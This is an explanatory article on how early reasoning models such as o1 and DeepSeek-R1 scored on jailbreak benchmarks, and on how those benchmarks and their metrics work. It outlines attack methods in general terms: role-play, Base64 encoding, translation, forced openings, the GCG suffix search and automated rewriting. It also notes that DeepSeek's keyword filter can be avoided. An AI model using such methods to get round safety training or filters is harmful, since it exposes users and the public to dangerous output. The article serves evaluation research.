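# How the first reasoning models fared on jailbreak tests built for chatbots

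## What are jailbreak benchmarks, and what do their scores mean?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak benchmark is a set of harmful requests and attacks with a method for scoring the responses. Researchers use it to compare how well different models keep to their safety training. The best-known benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. They were designed for chat models, which are language models trained to answer directly, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

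The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Companies and outside researchers ran these models on jailbreak tests built for earlier chatbots, and the results ranged from some of the best scores on record to almost total failure.

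### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview came first. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced it, o1's performance rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more time spent on the chain of thought. Four other companies followed within six months:

- o1 (OpenAI): preview in September 2024, full release in December 2024. Closed weights. Users saw a summary of the chain of thought, not the chain itself.
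- QwQ (Alibaba): preview in November 2024. Open weights, visible chain of thought.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google): experimental release in December 2024. Closed weights, chain of thought visible at launch in Google's AI Studio.
- DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek): January 2025. Open weights, visible chain of thought.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic): February 2025. Closed weights, chain of thought visible when the user switched on extended thinking.

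Open weights and a visible chain of thought both matter for a safety test. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters its maker applies to the hosted version. A visible chain of thought is extra text that may contain harmful material. The older benchmarks have no rule for whether to count this text, because they were built for models that produced only an answer.

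### What a suite contains

A jailbreak benchmark, or suite, has three parts: a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks that reword those requests or embed them in other text, and a grader that decides whether the model's response was harmful. The grader is usually another model, called an autograder. Five suites recur in this literature.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure the paper's own attack. AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Later researchers mostly reused the instructions.

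AdvBench contains many repeats. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it and aimed to be broader. HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 standard ones, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 "contextual" ones that come with a supporting document, and 110 that come with an image. The paper tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still treats HarmBench as a standard benchmark.

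*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller and emphasises reproducibility. It pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless request on the same topic, so that testers can see whether a model simply refuses everything. It also includes the attack prompts, which other researchers can replay against a new model. Of the 100 behaviours, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and an earlier competition, so a model that does well on all three benchmarks has passed some of the same tests more than once.

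Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) created StrongREJECT because they thought researchers were exaggerating how well jailbreaks worked. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they argued that many published success rates near 100% counted responses that would help nobody. They wrote or selected 313 requests that leading models refused when asked plainly, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. In the main experiment, they applied 37 attacks to these requests.

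Unlike the other benchmarks, WildJailbreak is mainly a training set. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched real conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics, found about 5,700 distinct clusters of them, and combined two to seven tactics at a time to disguise harmful requests. The resulting dataset has 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses for training, plus a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

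Four kinds of attack in these suites need no special tools. Role-play attacks ask the model to speak as a character who has no rules. Encoding attacks write the request in a cipher or in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. Translation attacks put the request into a language that safety training probably covered thinly, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Forced openings tell the model to begin its response with words of agreement.

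The other two kinds rely on computation. An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish, that a search program finds and attaches to the request. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works on a model with open weights. At each step it uses the model's gradients to pick promising replacements for the suffix's tokens (word fragments), tries a batch of them, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its response by agreeing. Suffixes found on one model often work on others, including closed ones. In automatic rewriting, a second language model rephrases the request, reads the response and tries again, or adds persuasive arguments to the request. Souly and colleagues found that rewriting attacks were the most effective of those they tried.

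AdvBench is paired with suffix attacks. HarmBench adds automatic rewriting and human-written templates, and JailbreakBench has a similar but smaller mix. StrongREJECT covers all six kinds of attack. Some of the attacks were already outdated in 2024. Chao and colleagues tried a popular role-play template that worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspected that OpenAI had trained its models to resist it.

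### Why the attacks worked on chat models

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with certain cheerful words. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow those words, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. To check that the particular words matter, Wei and colleagues replaced them with a plain greeting, which cut GPT-4's rate of harmful responses on 32 harmful prompts from 22%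 to 6%.

The second failure is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from a huge and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much narrower range, so it has abilities that safety training did not cover. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, and it gave harmful responses to 34% of requests encoded that way, against 3% of the same requests in plain English. The older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it could not read most of the encoded requests, and it gave harmful responses to only 3% of them.

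Attacks that combined several techniques worked best. One told the model how to begin its answer, banned the usual phrases of refusal, encoded the request in Base64 and placed several restrictions on format. It succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 also shows that training a model to refuse one kind of attack may not protect it from others. It refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 prompts.

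Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix either failure, and that safety mechanisms would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Consistent with this, Mazeika and colleagues found that size made no difference to robustness within a family of models. Robustness differed greatly between families, which they attributed to training data and methods.

The two failure modes remain a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation prominent but says the underlying causes are not understood well enough. Researchers still build on the account. The experiments in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) test mismatched generalisation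 by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

On this account, reasoning could make a model either more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. A model that works through a cipher step by step can read disguised requests that GPT-4 could not, so its safety training has to cover more cases. But it also has a chance to notice that the request it decoded is harmful. OpenAI made roughly this second argument for o1, writing that a model that reasons about safety rules handles unfamiliar situations better.

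### How a response becomes a score

Graders disagree about what counts as harm. For Mazeika and colleagues an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, so malicious code counts even when it contains errors. They chose this standard to keep a model's safety apart from its skill. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how much the response would help an attacker, and their autograder applies this formula:

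score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5 rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but contains nothing useful. A response can therefore count as a full success on HarmBench but score close to 0 on StrongREJECT.

One group reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues later reran that group's showcase example, they got vague text with no usable information. They also found that the attacks that most reduce refusals tend to make the model's answers worse. When they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions, GPT-4o's marks fell most under the attacks that were best at preventing refusals. A reasoning model might well lose less of its ability under a cipher than a chat model does. It would then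 score as more harmful on StrongREJECT even if it were no more willing to help.

Some graders are inaccurate. The crudest searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Souly and colleagues found that it overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human judges. Chao and colleagues tested six graders on 300 responses that people had labelled, and agreement with the human majority ranged from 56% for phrase-matching to about 91% for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. HarmBench's own grader agreed with the majority on 78% of these responses, compared with 93% agreement on HarmBench's own examples. Much of the gap came from harmless responses that Chao and colleagues had included and the grader marked as harmful. Small differences between two models' scores therefore mean little if the scores came from different graders.

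Scores also depend on the maximum response length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this limit alone could move success rates by up to 30% under phrase-matching, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. JailbreakBench's default is 150 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it reaches its answer, so testers must depart from the standard settings.

With the responses graded, the commonest summary is the attack success rate: the share of attempts that draw a harmful response, as decided by a grader. In symbols, for N attempts:

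attack success rate = (number of responses graded harmful) / N

A lower score indicates a safer model, but the score depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Zou and colleagues' best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure was 86.6%.

OpenAI prefers a harsher measure for StrongREJECT, which it calls goodness@0.1. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report that accompanied the model, defines this as the model's safety against the most effective tenth of attacks on each request. Higher is safer. Souly and colleagues did not use OpenAI's name for the measure. The definition seems to mean that the tester ranks the attacks on one request by how harmful the responses were, keeps the top tenth, averages their harm scores and subtracts the result from 1. The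 model's score is the average over all requests.

Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on one request. The top tenth is then two attacks, and if exactly two succeed fully, the attack success rate is a modest 10% while goodness@0.1 is 0. Other outcomes look like this:

| Attacks that succeed fully, out of 20 | Attack success rate | goodness@0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 |
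| 20 | 100% | 0 |

The last two rows show a weakness of goodness@0.1, which gives the same score to a model that falls to two attacks and one that falls to all of them. But it more closely reflects the position of a real attacker, who can try many methods and needs only one to work.

Goodness@0.1 also depends on how successes are spread across requests. Suppose 20 attacks are tried on each of ten requests, and 20 of the 200 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 10% however those successes are spread, but goodness@0.1 is 0 if two attacks succeed on each request and 0.9 if all 20 successes are on one request.

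The best jailbreak attack can be far more effective than the typical one. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, most attacks averaged below 0.3 on the StrongREJECT scale, while the strongest averaged 0.74. Choosing the most effective attack for each request raised the average to 0.95.

### Bare requests and attacked requests

A "HarmBench score" may refer to either of two different tests. Some testers send the harmful requests unchanged, which Mazeika and colleagues call Direct Request. Others apply attacks first. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, on the standard behaviours, the unchanged requests had an attack success rate of 7.0%. The strongest attack, a form of automatic rewriting whose prompts had been developed against GPT-4, had a rate of 81.9%. Old human-written templates had a rate of 1.5%, lower than that of the unchanged requests, perhaps because the model had learned to recognise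 them.

These figures are not comparable, and a low score on bare requests is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. The choice of requests also affects the score. With no attack applied, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to 16.5% of the standard behaviours and 43% of the contextual ones. To compare two published HarmBench scores, a reader needs to know which behaviours, attacks (if any) and grader the testers used.

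Replaying stored attack prompts is the easiest way to test a new model, but another limit is that the prompts were tuned to older models. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve once a defence is in place. The same logic applies to a new reasoning model tested with prompts written for GPT-4 or Vicuna.

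A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a small model trained only on harmful examples gave harmful responses to 0.2% of the harmful test prompts, but it also refused 54.4% of the harmless ones that resembled jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut those refusals to 1.6%, while the attack success rate rose only to 1.7%.

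## How much more robust were OpenAI's o1 models than GPT-4o?

OpenAI's o1 models were far more robust than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, the public jailbreak benchmark OpenAI used. The difference was small on several of the company's other tests, and by January 2025 some showed no difference. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and it had trained the o1 models to reason about its safety rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

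### o1-preview in September 2024

The first scores appeared on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o on five tests of harmful requests and two of harmless ones:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals: share of safe responses | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Challenging refusals (jailbreaks and edge cases): share of safe responses | 0.714 | 0.934 |
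| WildChat, most harmful conversations: share of safe responses | 0.945 | 0.971 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.770 | 0.960 |
| StrongREJECT: goodness@0.1 | 0.220 | 0.840 |
| OpenAI's own harmless edge cases: share answered | 0.910 | 0.930 |
| XSTest: share answered | 0.924 | 0.976 |

Higher scores are better in every row. WildChat is a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI took the 200 that its moderation software rated most harmful in each category. XSTest is a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

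On all three tests, o1-preview's failure rate or harm score was roughly a fifth of GPT-4o's. It failed 4% of the time on human-sourced jailbreaks, compared with 23% for GPT-4o, and 6.6% of the time on the challenging refusals, compared with 28.6%. Against the most effective tenth of StrongREJECT attacks, its average harm score was 0.16, compared with 0.78. The gain on StrongREJECT looks much larger than the others when successes are counted instead of failures, partly because GPT-4o started so low.

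The gain also varied with the subject of the request. Within the challenging set, the share of safe responses to requests for exploitative sexual content rose from GPT-4o's 48.3% to 94.9%. For severe harassment, it rose only from 84.5% to 90.0%.

o1-preview answered slightly more of the harmless questions than GPT-4o did, so it did not earn its scores by refusing everything. But as OpenAI describes the two harmless sets, neither contains innocent requests written to look like jailbreaks, which WildJailbreak does include. A model that refused anything in a cipher or a role-play could have done well on every test in the table.

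### The full o1 in December 2024

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December. In the system card for that release, OpenAI used the same four jailbreak tests as in September's card:

- Production jailbreaks: attacks that OpenAI found in real ChatGPT traffic.
- Jailbreak augmented examples: publicly known jailbreaks applied to requests from the standard refusal test.
- Human-sourced jailbreaks: attacks that human testers wrote.
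- StrongREJECT, scored by goodness@0.1.

OpenAI showed the results in a bar chart and reported that the o1 family did significantly better than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT. In February 2025, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gave an exact figure for o1, a goodness@0.1 of 0.87, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5, released after o1, was OpenAI's largest chat model at the time, and OpenAI trained it with methods similar to GPT-4o's. On StrongREJECT, it was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, so neither size nor a later release date is enough to explain o1's score. The comparison cannot separate the effects of reasoning and the new safety training, because o1 had both.

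The full o1 scored lower than o1-preview on two tests. In the December card, 92% of its responses on the challenging refusals were safe, slightly below o1-preview's 93.4%, and it answered 94% of the XSTest questions, compared with 97.6% for o1-preview.

On 20 December, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) widened the comparison to other companies' models, testing o1 beside GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It plotted StrongREJECT scores against XSTest scores to show whether a model resists jailbreaks only by refusing too much. It reported that o1 improved on the best trade-off between the two that the other models offered. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, judged o1 substantially ahead of the competition and called the results better than expected. None of the rivals was a reasoning model, so the comparison cannot show how o1 stood against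 other reasoning models.

### Why GPT-4o's score rose from 0.22 to 0.37

GPT-4o's goodness@0.1 was 0.22 in September 2024 and 0.37 four months later. The two scores belong to different versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept updating. The higher score first appeared in the *o3-mini System Card* of 31 January 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) reported scores for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the latest versions of the models already on the market, so their scores might differ slightly from those it published at launch.

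GPT-4o's rise of 0.15 on StrongREJECT is more than slight, but other GPT-4o scores rose too. Its share of safe responses on the challenging refusals went from 71.3% in the December card to 80% in the January card. In another test, the model plays a maths tutor told not to reveal an answer, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o passed 33% of the time in December and 62% in January. Between the two cards, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to put instructions from OpenAI and developers above those from users. OpenAI did not say how much this or any other update contributed to the StrongREJECT score, and a change in the test itself may have contributed.

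The reasoning models' lead was somewhat smaller after the update. In September, o1-preview was 0.62 ahead of GPT-4o. In February, the full o1 was 0.50 ahead of the newer GPT-4o, even though o1 scored higher than o1-preview. Comparing o1's February score of 0.87 with GPT-4o's September score of 0.22 would exaggerate the lead.

OpenAI's small reasoning models gained less. They seem to have handled difficult requests about as well as the large ones, but to have had more trouble with the best jailbreaks. In September, o1-mini matched o1-preview almost exactly on the challenging refusals. In January, OpenAI reported a goodness@0.1 of 0.72 for o1-mini and 0.73 for o3-mini, a negligible difference. Against the most effective attacks, these models' average harm score was about 0.27, roughly twice that of the full o1 and a little under half that of GPT-4o.

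### Most of the gap lies in one test

How much more robust the reasoning models look depends heavily on which of the four jailbreak tests one reads. In January OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | o3-mini | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak augmented examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Production jailbreaks | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT (goodness@0.1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

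On the first three tests GPT-4o did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better. Nearly the whole gap lies in StrongREJECT.

Part of the reason is that the other tests had become too easy. If every model scores close to 1, a test cannot show which is the most robust. OpenAI calls this saturation, and its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of scores for its models, gives it as a reason for regularly updating the tests. OpenAI had also found the production jailbreaks in its own traffic, so it could have trained its models against them.

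The rest of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated. The first three cover all the prompts in a test, while goodness@0.1 covers only the most effective tenth of attacks. GPT-4o's 0.37 means that those attacks had an average harm score of 0.63. If the other nine tenths did no harm, the average harm over all attacks would be 0.063, and the same responses would have an average safety score of about 0.94. If the other attacks were as harmful as the top tenth, the average safety score would be 0.37. The published figure is compatible with any average between those two.

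A jailbreak copied from an old forum post would probably have failed as often against GPT-4o as against o3-mini, but someone who tried dozens of methods on the same request would have had a much better chance of succeeding with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's score on human-sourced jailbreaks rose from 0.77 in September to 0.97 in January, which eliminated o1-preview's original advantage. Some of the rise may reflect updates to GPT-4o, but the two sets of jailbreaks may also differ. In September OpenAI said only that the attacks came from human testers, while in January it said that Scale, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, had collected them and judged them highly harmful.

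GPT-4.5 came last on StrongREJECT but had the highest score on the human-sourced test in February, at 0.99. Both o1 and GPT-4o scored 0.97 on that test.

A model could score high on the easier tests and still be unsafe. OpenAI also tested the models on two harder sets of prompts, drawn from recent attempts to break its newer models. GPT-4o responded safely to 50% of the first set and 40% of the second. o1 did better, at 63% and 68%, but still failed on about a third of the prompts.

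### What OpenAI's tests leave open

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat most of these measurements. StrongREJECT, WildChat and XSTest are public, but the two refusal tests and the other three jailbreak tests are OpenAI's own or were collected for it. Readers cannot check how varied the attacks in those three tests are or how closely they resemble the training data. StrongREJECT's public release is also a weakness, because Souly and colleagues released its data and code about seven months before o1-preview appeared, which gave OpenAI's developers time to study them.

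OpenAI also used its own policies as the standard for the refusal tests, with an autograder checking whether each response broke them. It had trained o1 to reason about these same policies. This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows its maker's rules, but a different definition of harm might produce a smaller or larger gap between the models.

OpenAI's private tests seem to have changed over time while keeping the same names. In December 2024, GPT-4o answered 91% of the harmless prompts in the standard refusal test, and o1 answered 93%. In February 2025, they answered 71% and 79%. OpenAI probably made the test harder or the grading stricter, though it did not say so, because the two models are unlikely to have both become so much more cautious within three months by coincidence.

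OpenAI announced its next two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, and this time the scoring of StrongREJECT had changed. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) dropped goodness@0.1 and gave the share of responses that were not unsafe. These are the published StrongREJECT figures side by side:

| Model | Sept 2024, goodness@0.1 | Jan 2025, goodness@0.1 | Feb 2025, goodness@0.1 | April 2025, share not unsafe |
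|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.37 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | – | – | 0.34 | – |
| o1-preview | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| o1-mini | – | 0.72 | – | – |
| o1 | – | – | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| o3-mini | – | 0.73 | – | – |
| o3 | – | – | – | 0.97 |
| o4-mini | – | – | – | 0.96 |

o1 appears to improve from 0.87 to 0.97 between February and April, but the new measure could produce that rise with no change in the model. By the same arithmetic as before, a model with a goodness@0.1 of 0.87 has an average safety score somewhere between 0.87 and 0.99. (This assumes that both measures grade individual responses alike, which OpenAI did not say.) The April figures therefore cannot show whether o3 was harder to jailbreak than the o1 of February. They show only that o3 and o4-mini performed about as well as the o1 of April on an easier measure. OpenAI left GPT-4o out of the April table. On the new measure its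 score could have been anything from about 0.37 to 0.94, so o3's lead over it might have been huge or barely visible.

On human-sourced jailbreaks in the same card, o3 scored 1, o4-mini 0.99 and o1 0.97, so this test also barely distinguishes them.

OpenAI soon returned to the harsher measure, goodness@0.1, which its evaluations hub used to describe StrongREJECT in May 2025. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, and OpenAI used StrongREJECT v2. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted the attacks better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that its reasoning models were unusually robust. The Claude models mostly had reasoning switched on as well. OpenAI cautioned that it was not attempting an exact comparison, because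 each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's.

All the jailbreak tests in the system cards reuse known attacks. As thezvi pointed out, attackers had essentially designed those attacks against models without deliberative alignment, and new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought were to be expected. In a public contest in January 2025, human attackers succeeded about as often against o3-mini as against GPT-4o, although o3-mini scored twice as high on StrongREJECT.

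## How did DeepSeek-R1 score, and which safeguards were counted?

DeepSeek-R1 did badly on jailbreak tests when testers ran it without a separate filter. In DeepSeek's own test, 86% of R1's responses to jailbreak prompts were unsafe, compared with 12% for OpenAI's o1. With the filter that DeepSeek uses on its official service, R1's figure fell to 4%. R1's scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says whether the filter was on. Outsiders cannot switch off the maker's filters on a closed model such as o1.

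### The Cisco test of January 2025

R1's weakness became widely known on 31 January 2025, when researchers at Cisco, the American network-equipment company, and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of six models. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests and ran an automated attack for each. An attack counted as successful if it found any jailbreak that worked. Software checked the responses for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The team set each model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. The whole test cost less than $50.

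The attack succeeded on all 50 requests to R1. The other models did better, though some only slightly:

| Model | Type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Chat | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Chat | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Chat | between 36% and 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Chat | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Reasoning | 26% |

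News outlets reported these rates piecemeal. Dyos's (2025) *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* gave the figure for o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave Claude's. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 96% for Llama and 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The 86% is almost certainly GPT-4o's rate, because a reader commenting under Cisco's post gave that figure for ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gave only a range for Gemini.

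Some of these reports, including SecurityWeek's, call the OpenAI model o1. Cisco lists o1-preview in its description of its method, so the 26% figure does not apply to the full o1.

Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 had almost no resistance to this attack. The attack succeeded on all of them, so its true success rate across HarmBench is very likely above 93% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But 50 requests are too few to rank models with similar scores. R1 and Llama 3.1 405B differed by only two requests. The attack succeeded 13 times against o1-preview, which is consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 40%, and 18 times against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with about 24% to 50%. So o1-preview may have been no more robust than Claude, which was a chat model.

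The test also does not show why R1 failed. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, might have compromised R1's safety. Cisco could have checked this by running the same attack on DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base, but it did not. Llama 3.1 405B, which was not trained as a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Cisco also did not say how many attempts its algorithm made on each request, or whether it used R1 through DeepSeek's service or ran the downloaded weights.

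Cisco's own researchers have since warned that a success rate from single prompts, like this one, may not be enough to base safety decisions on. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

### How DeepSeek's filter works

DeepSeek published its own safety results later in 2025, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that introduced the model (DeepSeek, 2025). The company added safety details in response to peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

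DeepSeek reported many of the results for R1 and V3 twice, once for the model alone and once with its "risk control system". This is a filter outside the model, and it works in four steps:

1. After each turn of a conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in unsafe requests.
2. If a keyword matches, the system sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards.
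3. V3 analyses the response and lists any standards it breaks.
4. The system uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

The standards cover illegal advice, discrimination, self-harm, privacy, false medical advice and other topics, and one requires responses to comply with local laws and policies. The prompt for V3 includes a warning about role-play and other jailbreak methods, and a statement that a disclaimer does not excuse an unsafe response.

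A request that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3, so an attacker who guessed the list might avoid the filter. The filter also protects only the services that use it. DeepSeek advised developers who run R1 themselves to build something similar.

### DeepSeek's in-house questions

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions in all. GPT-4o graded every response as safe, unsafe or rejected. A "safe" response engages with the question and warns about the risks, while a "rejected" one declines to answer. DeepSeek checked a sample of the grades against human judgements and found more than 95% agreement.

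These are the percentages of unsafe responses to the plain questions, with no jailbreak applied:

| Model | Discrimination | Illegal behaviour | Harmful behaviour | Ethical issues | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 14.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 10.7 |
| o1 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
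| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.3 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 8.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 9.1 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

Qwen2.5 is an open chat model from Alibaba. The GPT-4o in this table is the version from May 2024.

Without the filter, R1 had the highest overall rate of unsafe responses, though GPT-4o was close behind. DeepSeek's statement that R1 handled questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well is true only with the filter on. Without it, R1 had the worst score of any model in that category.

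DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, using only a sample of the questions for the less common languages, for a total of 9,330. For this set, it gave 5 points for a safe response, 4 for a rejection and none for an unsafe response, and reported each model's total as a percentage of the maximum. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter, about the same as V3 (75.3%) and GPT-4o (75.2%). With the filter it scored 85.9%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. Without the filter, R1 scored at least 60% in every language, while V3 fell below 60% in one and GPT-4o in two.

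On plain questions, R1 was somewhat less safe than most of its rivals. DeepSeek described the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's.

### The jailbreak test

That summary does not hold for jailbreaks. DeepSeek assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates, joined them at random to its in-house questions and ran the models again:

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, plain | Rejected, jailbreak |
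|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

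Jailbreaks raised R1's unsafe rate by 61 percentage points, and no other model's by more than 19. R1 also declined less often when a question came inside a jailbreak, while GPT-4o, o1, Claude and Qwen declined far more often, apparently in reaction to the template itself.

o1 had the lowest unsafe rate of any model tested without DeepSeek's filter, but it also rejected half of the plain questions and four fifths of the jailbreaks. DeepSeek presumed that OpenAI was using strict controls outside the model. Because every question in the set concerned something risky, the test cannot show how often o1 would reject a harmless request.

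With the filter on, R1's unsafe rate was lower for jailbreaks (4.3%) than for plain questions (8.5%), possibly because the jailbreak templates contain words on the keyword list, which would send more conversations to V3 for review. The filter worked mostly by refusing, which raised R1's rejection rate to 87.3%. Only about 8% of responses answered the prompt safely.

### Which safeguards each score includes

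DeepSeek stated that the results for other companies' models reflected both the models' own training and any filters their makers applied. Testers can run an open model without a filter, but they normally cannot bypass the filters on a closed model. They often cannot tell whether the closed model or its filter refused a prompt.

R1's 85.9% therefore measures the model without its filter, while o1's 12.1% includes the effect of whatever protection OpenAI had placed around it. For comparing the safety of the companies' services, the fairer figure for R1 is the 4.3% it scored with the filter, which is lower than o1's. Even this comparison somewhat favours DeepSeek, because it designed both the filter and the test, and probably used similar ideas of harm for each.

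The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads R1, because a malicious user would have no reason to add a filter. The later DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same weakness. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, low-skilled attackers defeated its safeguards in 98–100% of attempts.

The missing filter cannot fully explain R1's score, because DeepSeek also tested V3 without a filter, and V3 gave unsafe responses to 36.4% of the jailbreaks. The two models share a base, so the difference of almost 50 points in this test must come from R1's later training or from the way DeepSeek graded a visible chain of thought.

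### HarmBench and the visible chain of thought

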